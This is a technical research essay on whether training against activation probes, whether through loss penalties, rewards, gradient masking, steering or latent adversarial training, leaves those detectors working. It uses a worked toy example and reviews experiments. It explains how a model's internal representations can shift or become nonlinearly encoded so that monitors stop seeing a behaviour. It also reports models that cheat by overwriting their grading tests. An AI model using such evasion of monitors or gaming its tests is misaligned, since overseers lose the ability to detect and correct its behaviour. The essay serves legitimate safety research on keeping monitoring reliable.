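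The distinction between direct and indirect pressure doesn't cover every way that training can make a detector fail. When a developer deletes a direction from the gradient, the detector's score appears in neither the loss nor the reward, so by these definitions the detector is under neither kind of pressure. But if Goodfire is right, the model will learn the concept in another form, and a probe that reads the deleted direction will miss it. Temporary steering raises the same problem, because it also changes what the model learns without rewarding a low score. For these methods, a developer needs to consider what the model can still learn from the training data and where else in its activations it could store it.

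## A worked example: what each use does to a measured activation

This example uses an invented model whose activation has only two entries, so every use can be worked through by hand. The results follow from the assumptions, so they illustrate how each use works but are not evidence about real language models.

Call the activation h = (h1, h2). The strength of some unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, is

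b = 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2

and the detector's reading is the first entry, d = h1. The detector is imperfect from the start, because it misses whatever h2 contributes. Training begins at h = (0, 0), where there is no behaviour, and uses texts that show the behaviour at full strength, b = 1. The loss is (b − 1)².

b rises by 0.6 per unit of h1 and by 0.8 per unit of h2, so the gradient pushes h in the direction (0.6, 0.8). After a distance s in that direction, h = (0.6s, 0.8s) and b = 0.36s + 0.64s = s. Ordinary training therefore stops at s = 1, where h = (0.6, 0.8) and d = 0.6. Every other point on the line 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 = 1 would fit the texts equally well. Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove that for problems of this kind, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the solution closest to zero.

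All along this path, d = 0.6b, so a developer who wants to flag behaviour above half strength can set the threshold at d = 0.3. Any use that changes h only by changing b keeps h on the path, so the threshold stays correct. A use that treats h1 differently from h2 can push h off the path.

| Use | Final h | Behaviour b | Reading d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Loss penalty | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0 |
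| Reward penalty | (0.44, 0.59) | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Steering by (1, 0), then removed | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Steering by (2, 0), then removed | (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| Masking the gradient along h1 | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial perturbation, h moves | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Adversarial perturbation, later layers ignore h | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Perfect data filter | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

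### Penalty in the loss

With a penalty on the squared reading, the loss becomes (b − 1)² + d². Both terms are zero when h1 = 0 and 0.8·h2 = 1, which gives h2 = 1.25. The model then shows the full behaviour while the detector reads zero. A probe refitted on the trained model would use h2 and find the behaviour again.

The reading rises from zero to 0.24 as b reaches 0.61, then falls back while b continues to 1. A developer watching only the detector would see a problem appear and then go away.

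Training ends at the same point for any positive penalty weight, but takes longer to get there when the weight is small. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, the model first learns the behaviour almost as usual and arrives near (0.6, 0.8). It then moves slowly along the line b = 1 towards (0, 1.25). The reading takes about 150 times as long to fall by half as the behaviour took to get halfway. A weak penalty in a short run could therefore leave the detector mostly working.

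Wehner and Fritz added the frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity, with a weight of 1, to the ordinary language-modelling loss. For convenience, the example instead penalises the square of the reading, which is smallest when the reading is zero.

The blind spot also depends on the mismatch between d and b. If the detector measured the behaviour exactly (d = b), the loss would be (b − 1)² + b². No activation makes both terms zero, so the model would settle at b = 0.5, and the detector would still read b accurately.

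### Penalty in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the same penalty enters as a reward of −(b − 1)² − d² for each answer that the model samples. Suppose that the answers vary in how strongly they show the behaviour, and that each one's reading is 0.6 times its behaviour. The reward is then

−(b − 1)² − (0.6b)²

which is highest where 2(1 − b) = 0.72b. This gives b = 2/2.72 = 0.74 and d = 0.44. Because no gradient passes through the reading, the activation stays on the original path, and the penalty buys a modest reduction in the behaviour itself.

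This result depends mostly on the assumption about the sampled answers. Suppose instead that the developer produced variety by adding random noise to h1 and h2 separately. Some samples would then combine the same behaviour with a lower reading, and those samples would get a higher reward. Training on the reward alone would move the average activation to (0, 1.25), the same point the loss penalty leads to. Language models normally sample words, not activations, but the calculation shows that a reward protects the detector only to the extent that the samples provide no way to separate b from d.

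### Steering during training

With the steering vector (1, 0) in place during training, the rest of the model receives (1, 0) at the start, which gives b = 0.6. Training has to supply only the remaining 0.4, so it moves h by 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8), to (0.24, 0.32). When the developer removes the vector, the behaviour is 0.4 and the reading is 0.24.

The vector (2, 0) gives b = 1.2, which is more than the texts require. Training now pushes the other way, to h = −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −0.16), and removing the vector leaves b = −0.2 and d = −0.12. The model ends up with less of the behaviour than it started with. Grant and colleagues saw a similar result in real training, where activations ended lower along the "evil" direction than the untrained model's.

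A vector (ε, 0) gives b = 1 − 0.6ε and d = 0.6b. The reading still tracks the behaviour if the developer takes it after removing the vector. During training with (1, 0), a detector placed after the steering step would read 1.24, of which 1 comes from the vector.

### Masking the gradient

Suppose the developer tries to keep the behaviour out of the model by deleting the gradient's h1 component. The push (0.6, 0.8) then becomes (0, 0.8), so only h2 changes, until 0.8·h2 = 1. The result is (0, 1.25) again.

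This is the same blind spot that the loss penalty produced, though nothing in training rewarded a low reading. As in Goodfire's pirate example, the model learned the behaviour in another form. This time the reading never rises, so the developer doesn't even get a temporary warning.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, derive a similar result for a two-layer linear network. Their method is stronger than a mask because it removes a direction from the activation as well as from the gradient. No gradient reaches the removed direction, so the old encoding of the unwanted feature stays unchanged. A new encoding immediately starts to grow along the direction the output layer already uses to read the other features.

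A mask's effect on a detector depends on which direction the mask leaves open. If the developer blocks h2 instead, all the learning has to go through h1, which ends at 1/0.6 = 1.67. The detector then reads that value instead of the 0.6 that ordinary training would have given. *Gradient Routing* (2024) develops this constructive kind of masking for real networks, using masks of ones and zeros to confine what the model learns from particular training examples to a chosen part of it.

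### Attacks on the activation

Adversarial training starts from a model that already has the behaviour, at (0.6, 0.8), and tries to remove it robustly. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes the standard procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop looks for a small push on the activations that brings out bad outputs, and the outer loop holds that push fixed and updates the weights so that the model resists it. The push needs a size limit. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, capped its length at 6.0 and used 16 steps to find each push.

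Here a push can have a length of at most 0.5, and b must be at most 0 under any such push. The most damaging push is (0.3, 0.4), which points along (0.6, 0.8) and raises b by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. Without a push, b must therefore be at most −0.5. The shortest move that achieves this is 1.5 units back along (0.6, 0.8), to (−0.3, −0.4). The reading falls with the behaviour, to −0.3.

The kind of limit matters as well. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL work through an attacker who may change every entry by up to a fixed amount. With a limit of 0.5 per entry, the attacker could raise b by 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7. Across thousands of entries, tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

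The model can also meet the requirement without moving h. Suppose the later layers multiply the behaviour by a number c, which starts at 1. The worst case is then 1.5c, and setting c to 0 makes the model safe against every push. But h is still (0.6, 0.8), so the detector reads 0.6 for a behaviour that no longer exists. If training updates both h and c with the same step size, c reaches 0 first, when h has moved only to (0.37, 0.49). The detector then reads 0.37, which is still above the threshold of 0.3.

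Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the developer built the detector to find. Fel and colleagues distinguish the concepts a model represents from those it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. A reading of 0.6 would then be a false alarm only if the detector was built to find concepts the model relies on.

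### Choosing the data

A perfect filter removes every text that shows the behaviour, so nothing pushes on h. It stays at (0, 0), and the detector works exactly as well as before.

Suppose the filter instead misses one text in ten. Fitting the missed texts still requires b = 1. If they resemble the ones the filter caught, they push h along (0.6, 0.8). Enough repetition then takes the model to where ordinary training would have taken it, with d = 0.6, so the detector still works and shows that the filter failed.

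But the missed texts are unlikely to be a random tenth, since the detector's output determined which texts were removed. If the detector missed them because they express the behaviour through h2 alone, they push only on h2, and the model ends at (0, 1.25). The model has then learned only the form of the behaviour that the detector misses.

### What two numbers leave out

The example lets training move h directly, whereas real training changes weights that the model uses for every token of every text. Grant and colleagues calculate that, to a first approximation, one training step changes a token's activation by the token's own gradient multiplied by a matrix, plus contributions from the gradients of all the other tokens. When they measured real updates, the activations moved only partly in the direction of their own gradients.

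This can change the results above. Suppose half of any push on one entry leaks into the other. The masked push (0, 0.8) then becomes (0.4, 0.8). Training ends at (0.45, 0.91), with full behaviour and a reading of 0.45, so the blind spot is mostly gone. If the leak has the opposite sign, training ends at (−1, 2), and the detector reads −1 for a model with the full behaviour.

A real model also has many layers. Fel and colleagues show that in a residual network, where each layer adds its output to a running total, every layer below the removed direction receives a signal to rebuild the missing feature, and layers above can write it back. They also simulated a developer who keeps finding the new direction and removing it. When this happened at least once every ten steps in a small network, the model kept using the feature, but a linear probe recovered at most 1.4% of its variance, while a small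 neural network used as a probe recovered 99%.

The model had learned to store the unwanted feature multiplied by another feature. Suppose the unwanted feature x and a second feature c are independent, and each is 1 or −1 equally often. The product x·c averages zero whether x is 1 or −1, so a linear probe can't separate the two cases. A later layer that also has c can multiply x·c by c to recover x. The worked example can't represent such a code because it has only h1 and h2, and each contributes a fixed share of b.

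The example's later layers are also mostly fixed, since the weights 0.6 and 0.8 never change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) points out that in real fine-tuning, updates to the features are coupled with updates to the layer that reads them. If the two weights in the example learn at the same rate as h, they produce part of the change in b, and ordinary training reaches b = 1 with a reading of 0.47 instead of 0.6. The detector loses sensitivity even though no one trained on it. The mask still produces a reading of zero, with h2 at 0.85 and its weight up from 0.8 to 1.17.

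The steering results are based on the assumption that training can exactly cancel what the vector adds. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. Steering shifts the sum of a layer's input and output, while fine-tuning the layer changes only its output, so removing the vector may leave a remainder that 1 − 0.6ε doesn't predict. The formula also puts no upper limit on ε. At ε = 100, it gives b = −59 and a perfectly accurate reading, but Grant and colleagues' model produced only incoherent text after training at that strength.

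Finally, the example has a single behaviour that varies only in strength, while a language model can start producing new kinds of output. In the reward calculation, the best available answer earned −0.26. An answer that showed the full behaviour but had a reading of zero would earn 0, and would spread as the vague lie did in the earlier example. New outputs can also score well without containing the original behaviour. When Fel and colleagues kept training on a harmfulness score for a long time, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals.

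## Probe penalties and probe rewards: does it matter whether the gradient passes through the probe?

In the worked example, a penalty in the loss stopped the detector from detecting the behaviour, while a penalty in the reward left it accurate as long as the sampled answers gave no way to separate the behaviour from the detector's reading. Experiments on real models mostly find the same difference, but its size depends on the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty barely harmed the probe it used, while a strong one made the probe useless within 50 training steps.

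### The penalty and its gradient

Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned their model on toxic comments with the loss

L_total = L_LM + λ·p(h), where p(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, h is the average activation at layer 20, p(h) is the probe's estimated probability that the text is toxic, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's parameters w and b are frozen, so training can lower the second term only by changing h.

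The slope of the penalty with respect to h is

∂(λp)/∂h = λ·p(1 − p)·w

leaving aside a rescaling of the entries of h, which multiplies each entry of w by a constant. Training moves h against this slope, so the penalty always pushes in the direction −w, whatever the text is about. Only the strength varies. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the probe is undecided, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty pushes hardest on borderline texts and hardly at all on those that the probe is sure are toxic.

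Backpropagation carries this push from layer 20 back to the weights of the earlier layers. The later layers, which turn the activations into words, get no gradient from the penalty. They learn only from L_LM, which falls as the model gets better at predicting toxic comments. Training can therefore lower both terms by shifting the activations at layer 20 and adjusting the later layers to match.

Wehner and Fritz averaged h over all the tokens in a training batch, so the penalty pushed equally on every token, regardless of how toxic the comment was. This mostly lowers all the scores together, which ruins a fixed threshold but doesn't change the AUC. Wehner and Fritz think this is roughly what happened in their model, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

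Representation rerouting, an older method better known as circuit breakers, moves activations on purpose. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Its loss pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values and keeps those for harmless text in place, which disrupts the model when it starts to write something harmful. A probe fitted before this training could stop detecting harmful text even if the method worked perfectly, so the probe's failure would not be a sign of evasion.

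### A small experiment on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz tested the penalty by imagining a developer who wants to train a model on unfiltered text without making it more toxic. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B with λ = 1 for one pass over 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of online discussions. Without the penalty, the share of toxic replies to 100 test prompts rose from 22% to 38%. With it, the share rose to 35%, only three fewer replies.

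For the preference training, they had the original model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then trained the model with DPO, using the reply scored least toxic as the preferred answer and the one scored most toxic as the rejected answer. The scores came from a text classifier in one run, a single probe in another and the average of ten probes in a third. Toxic replies fell from 23% to between 11% and 15%.

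| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from 10 probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
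| Preferences, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Compared with the run without a penalty, the single-probe penalty lowered the AUC of the training probe by 0.032 and that of the held-out probes by 0.010, while the refitted probes did slightly better. Direct pressure on one probe should produce this pattern, but the effect is small.

The preference runs are more surprising. Training on the choices of a text classifier, which does not read activations, lowered the held-out probes' AUC to 0.866, the worst damage to detectors in the whole experiment. When a single probe made the choices instead, their AUC was 0.938.

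Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training makes the model distinguish preferred from rejected replies. This would encourage the model to keep the features that a probe reads when the probe has chosen the pairs, but not when a text classifier has.

This explanation is incomplete, because the probe scored every reply before training began, using the original model's activations. DPO used only the resulting labels, so its loss did not directly reward keeping layer 20 readable. A more modest version is that the model already encoded the distinctions behind the probe's choices and could learn those choices with little change, while the classifier's choices required new distinctions. The mix of test cases may also have changed. If training on the classifier's choices removed the most blatantly toxic replies and left borderline ones, the remaining cases would be harder for any probe to rank,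 even if the model encoded toxicity as before.

The difference may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed on a one-billion-parameter model, and they warn that the results are noisy. If they computed the AUCs on the same 100 replies, the AUC of 0.866 depends on 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as its distance from 0.938.

Wehner and Fritz also tried penalties up to a thousand times stronger (λ = 1,000) with ten probes, and the share of toxic replies stayed between 32% and 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty. They report no AUCs for these runs, so the experiment doesn't show how a strong penalty affects the detector. Since the behaviour hardly changed, the penalty may well have changed the detector instead.

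### Stronger pressure

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes an experiment in which the probe provided the entire alignment signal. The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and Mistral 7B, which has little such tendency. The model wrote its own replies, and for every token with a raw probe score s, the loss was

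max(0, 1 + s)

Unlike the penalty on p(h), this penalty pushes equally hard on every token until that token's score falls to −1, and then stops. A second term kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful compliance from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless replies shifted together across the probe's boundary, so the probe stopped flagging anything. A new linear probe had an AUC of 0.88 on the trained Mistral and 0.90 on the trained Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

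So the penalty defeated the frozen probe without hiding the concept from other linear probes. But the new probes were tested on stored replies from a public dataset. These tests showed that the model could still tell harmful text from harmless text when reading it, which is a weaker result than showing that its activations reveal harmful text as the model writes it.

Fel and colleagues compared the two more directly, using reinforcement learning on a task where models can earn reward by cheating. They trained with a probe penalty, using either its full gradient or the gradient without the term that passes through the probe. With the full gradient, training suppressed the cheating but badly degraded the original probe, though refitting a linear probe restored monitoring. Without that term, the original probe stayed largely reliable. This is the best evidence so far that passing the gradient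 through the probe matters in itself, because the two methods are otherwise the same.

Blocking the gradient through the probe doesn't stop the probe's input from changing, however, because the model still changes at every step. Reinforcement learning can therefore degrade a probe that isn't used in the training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model trained on a coding reward. The frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and even a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

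### Reading a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues avoid this problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They wanted to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B, and fact-checking with a stronger model and web search was about 90 times as expensive per correction as using a probe.

Reinforcement learning from feature rewards uses one probe to find factual claims in the model's answer and another to estimate whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes a short continuation that keeps, retracts or corrects it. A frozen copy of the model then reads the continuation, and a reward probe on the copy's activations grades it. Retractions and corrections have separate reward probes. Training ran for 360 steps.

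The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction comes from using the probes while the model is answering. Prasad and colleagues break the figure down as follows:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, so that later claims didn't build on an earlier mistake.
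- 13 points came from repairing the flagged claims themselves.

Reaching the full figure also requires sampling 32 corrections for each flagged claim and using the reward probes to select the best one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model already achieved a reduction of about 31%.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 corrections twice, once reading activations from the frozen copy and once from the trained model. The system successfully corrected or retracted essentially the same shares of flagged claims both times. A developer could therefore run the probes on the trained model without keeping a second model in memory.

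This test used one seed and measured only how the probes rank alternative corrections of the same claim. It wouldn't detect a uniform shift in the scores, which would disrupt a monitor with a fixed threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so a false correction that Gemini wrongly accepted could have counted as a success at both stages. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

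The experiment by Prasad and colleagues can't support their claim, in Goodfire's summary of the research, that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing representations. The frozen copy reads only text, so the model would have gained no reward by changing its representations, however easy that was. The probes still worked, which shows only that the side effects of this training were small.

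Those side effects might have been small because the model hardly changed. Tsatsos left four models trained by reinforcement learning out of his study because, in a preliminary run, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the original models'. He concluded that models that had changed so little couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

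Goodfire develops training methods like this one as a business, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they leave probes intact. In its summary, Goodfire calls the result only a first data point.

Other researchers have since adopted the frozen copy. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses one, for the same reason, to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. It also reports that a probe can classify test examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no signal. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen copy to find reasoning steps that are only for show. One of its success measures comes from the same frozen probe that guided training, so evading the probe would look like an improvement on that measure.

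Text can still fool a frozen copy. In the hallucination experiment, the model had to reconsider only the claims that the monitoring probes flagged, and those probes caught 56% of hallucinations in the final tests. The reward probes never graded the claims that the monitoring probes missed.

### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, included a probe's score in the reward without using a frozen copy. They trained small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that graded their solutions. Without a countermeasure, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

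Their detector is a direction for taking shortcuts. They computed it from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing the problem and one about fixing it properly. During training, the current model's activations along this direction give each answer a score. The algorithm compares the scores within a group of 16 answers to the same problem, and z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the group's average. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

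r′ = r·(1 − α·sigmoid(z))

and otherwise r stays the same. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread to get each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. Wu and Tang therefore call the method Advantage Modification.

With α = 2, the cheating rates fell to 24.9% and 15.1%. With α = 1, Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time, which the reward formula may explain. Before the penalty, a successful cheat earns 3.5 and an honest program that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. At α = 1, a cheat one standard deviation above the average still earns 0.94, more than the honest failure. At α = 2, it earns −1.62.

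Wu and Tang measured cheating by whether the models rewrote the tests, so a broken detector can't explain the improvement. It is less clear whether the detector still worked after training with the penalty. Wu and Tang extracted the directions again after ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without the opportunity to cheat, and the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original ones. But they did this only for models trained without the penalty.

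Comparing answers within a group also creates an incentive to evade the detector. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average detector scores, so that a model can't earn a bonus by suppressing its score. But if all 16 answers cheat, those with below-average scores keep the full reward of 3.5, and subtracting the group's average gives them a positive advantage, so training favours the cheats that the detector scores as least like shortcuts. This could explain some of the cheating that remained, and testing the detector on those cheats would show whether it does.

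### Does reward pressure spread to more probes?

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that a gradient through one probe mainly defeats that probe, while a reward defeats others too. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs provide some evidence for this. The penalty lowered the AUC of the probe it used about three times as much as that of the held-out probes.

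An observation in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) supports the part about rewards. In early experiments, simple probes that averaged the activations or read only the last token were highly sensitive to answer length, and answers easily evaded them as they grew longer during reinforcement learning. Fitting more probes of the same design on other examples would probably not have helped, since length would have affected them all. The researchers switched to probes with an attention step, which learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, and the scores stayed reliable as answers grew longer. So this evasion could affect all probes of one design without affecting every detector.

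The preference runs in the toxicity experiment show no sign of evasion, contrary to the commenter's guess. The held-out probes kept an AUC of 0.938 with one probe as the judge and 0.994 with ten. But these runs can't settle the question, because they differed from the penalty runs in their texts and training algorithm as well as in whether the gradient passed through the probe. They also used labels fixed in advance, which gives a model less opportunity to learn to evade the probe than reinforcement learning, where the probe scores new answers at every step.

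Fel and colleagues vary only whether the gradient passes through the probe, but they examine the original probe and refitted ones. The dispute is about probes fitted separately before training and then left unchanged. To settle it, a researcher could train the same model both ways, stop both runs when the behaviour has fallen by the same amount, and test several dozen such probes.

Probe rewards are not necessarily more dangerous than probe penalties, even if they defeat more probes. An evasion learned from a reward shows up in the text, where a reader or a text classifier may notice it, while a gradient through the probe can hide a behaviour without changing the text. How noticeable the evasion is depends on its form, since a vaguely worded lie would be harder to spot than a long answer.

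### Does refitting keep a probe valid?

If a frozen probe fails because the activations have moved, the developer can refit it during training. Nanda expects refitting to make training more effective but also riskier. He worries that while a frozen probe puts pressure on one direction, repeated refitting puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". He thinks no probe will work after enough rounds of refitting.

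A commenter on Nanda's post found this inconsistent. Training against a probe can leave the representation alone, move it to where a refitted probe can find it, or turn it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Nanda is willing to risk the last outcome once, with a frozen probe. If the representation then moves and a refitted probe finds it, the commenter saw no reason to expect the next move to be worse.

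*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides the most direct test of refitting in language models, updating the probe on the current activations after each of 50 updates to the model. Training with the updated probes greatly reduced harmful compliance, unlike training with frozen probes. In a separate honesty experiment with Qwen3-14B, training raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, and to 75% with a set of 16. The models trained for harmlessness often changed the subject or wrote disrupted text, and explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies.

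The harmfulness probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but new linear probes fitted afterward had AUCs within 0.03 of those for the original models. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every update, some later layers became harder to read, although the best layer's AUC stayed within 0.04 of the original. Readability fell nearly as much in runs with frozen sets of nonlinear probes, so refitting was probably not the main cause.

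These results favour the commenter, but training lasted only 50 updates, and Nanda's prediction concerns what happens eventually. The way the researchers refitted the probe may also have contributed to the results. They always fitted it on the same stored replies, but the penalty applied only to the model's own new replies. The model could avoid the penalty by writing something harmless, and nothing directly rewarded it for making the stored harmful replies undetectable to the probe. If it had kept writing harmful text, it could have escaped a well-fitted probe only by making its activations for harmful and harmless text look alike, which is what Nanda fears.

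Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds on photos whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird, and penalised it for relying on the background. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the model encoded the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy in the hardest group of test photos from about 85% to 95%.

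The main task pushed the model to encode the background again. In a simplified version of the model, the new encoding grew in proportion to how much the background could still have helped reduce the task's errors. Each time Fel and colleagues moved the penalty onto the new direction, they removed that help and restarted the process. The re-encoding slowed as the model learned to classify the birds without the background.

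The effect on the detector depended on the penalty's formula. In these formulas, g is how strongly the model's answer responds to a change along the background direction, and a is the strength of the background in the activation. Some penalties used g², which is zero only if the answer stops depending on the background. At the last layer, these left the original probe with an AUC near 1. Others used (g·a)², which is also zero if a is zero. With these, the model stopped encoding the background at the last layer, and both the original probe and a new nonlinear one fell towards chance. At a middle layer, the original probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 under all of these penalties.

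A penalty on a probe's score resembles the second kind, since a model can satisfy it by removing the concept from the activation. Nanda's worry is therefore more serious for ordinary probe penalties than for penalties on what the model relies on. Removing the concept would be harmless if the model no longer used it, but in the worked example's simulation, the model kept using a feature that frequent refitting had made invisible to linear probes.

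Refitting may also be unnecessary. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment, rewarding the model with the score from a fixed direction on a frozen copy. Compared with the continuously updated probes they tested, this made models less harmful at the same level of general ability and made their harmfulness easier to monitor. The copy's activations for a given text never change, so refitting on the same labelled texts would produce the same probe. To catch text that the probe scores wrongly, a developer needs to label new text from the trained model.

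## Adversarial perturbation: does training under attack on the activations change what a detector reads?

In adversarial training on activations, the developer perturbs the model's activations in whatever way most provokes bad output and trains the model to behave well anyway. Unlike probe penalties and probe rewards, this method doesn't need a detector's score to decide how the model changes. It doesn't reward a low score, so it should put less pressure on detectors. But it still changes both the activations and the layers that use them, and researchers have measured little of the effect on probes.

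### A game in two steps

Before 2024, researchers had tried the method mostly on image models. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models to defend against failures that developers haven't found. A change in the activations that triggers a hidden failure may be easier to find than a prompt that triggers it, partly because such changes can produce states that no real prompt would.

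Split the model at the layer to be perturbed. The earlier layers f turn a text x into activations f(x), and the later layers g turn those into an output. If y is the desired output and L is the loss, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the inner step, the developer holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the perturbation δ that makes the desired output least likely. The search follows the slope of the loss and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the limit ε. Without this limit, δ could replace the activation with anything. Casper and colleagues also kept each entry of the perturbed activation within the range found in the current batch. In the outer step, the developer holds δ fixed and updates the weights, in the layers before and after the split, to make the desired output likely again.

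This form is untargeted because the perturbation can move the output away from y in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for removing specific behaviours. Its inner step minimises L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ ), where ỹ is a particular bad output, such as a harmful answer. They perturbed only the activations at the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer.

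Later work mostly varies the settings and the data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses four layers, a limit of 2.0 and 8 search steps to stop models leaking information. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains the model to disagree with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire while the perturbation pushes it to agree.

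### Two ways to mislead a detector

When ε is small, the worst perturbation points along the slope of the loss with respect to the activation h, so

max L ≈ L(h) + ε·‖∇L(h)‖

LAT is then roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the activation. The detector's score appears in neither term. The model can reduce the penalty by moving its activations to where small changes affect the loss less, or by making its later layers respond less to those changes. In the worked example, these were the two outcomes of adversarial training.

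If the activations move, a frozen probe can fail as it does after any other fine-tuning, and refitting it should repair the damage.

If the later layers stop responding, the detector can give false alarms that refitting won't fix, because the information is still in the activations but the model doesn't act on it. A probe meant to warn that the model is about to help with a harmful request would then flag requests that the model refuses, though those flags would be correct for a probe that only has to recognise harmful requests. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are close to perpendicular in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so readings of the two can differ.

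The bird experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that false alarms are the more likely problem. When they penalised only how strongly the model's answer depended on the photo's background, the original probe could still read the background almost perfectly. LAT's extra term also penalises dependence on information rather than its presence. But Fel and colleagues penalised one known direction in an image model, while LAT penalises every direction that affects the loss. The approximation that gives LAT this extra term may also be poor at the perturbation limits that developers use.

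### What happened to the refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how LAT changes a measured direction. It measures the refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. It compares the released Llama-2-7B-chat with a version trained under LAT at layer 4 and another trained with perturbations to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

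For each model, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and, within each pair, subtracted one prompt's layer 14 activation from the other's. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

| Model | Largest direction | Next largest | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
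| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT at layer 4 | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The differences became more concentrated after LAT, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. Most of the change is in the next-largest direction, whose share quadrupled. In plots of four other layers, harmful and harmless prompts also looked less clearly separated after LAT.

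Neither result shows whether a probe would still work. A direction can account for much of the variation because the harmful prompts all differ from the harmless ones in the same way, which helps a probe, or because the pairs differ widely from one another, which doesn't. The plots show only the two directions along which activations vary most. A probe may use a different direction, so a frozen probe could rank every prompt correctly even where the two groups overlap in the plot.

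Removing a direction while the model runs is more informative because it shows whether the model still uses that direction. The LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests with its own refusal direction removed, and 26% with the released model's direction removed. If LAT had moved refusal to an unrelated direction, removing the released model's direction should have had little effect on refusals.

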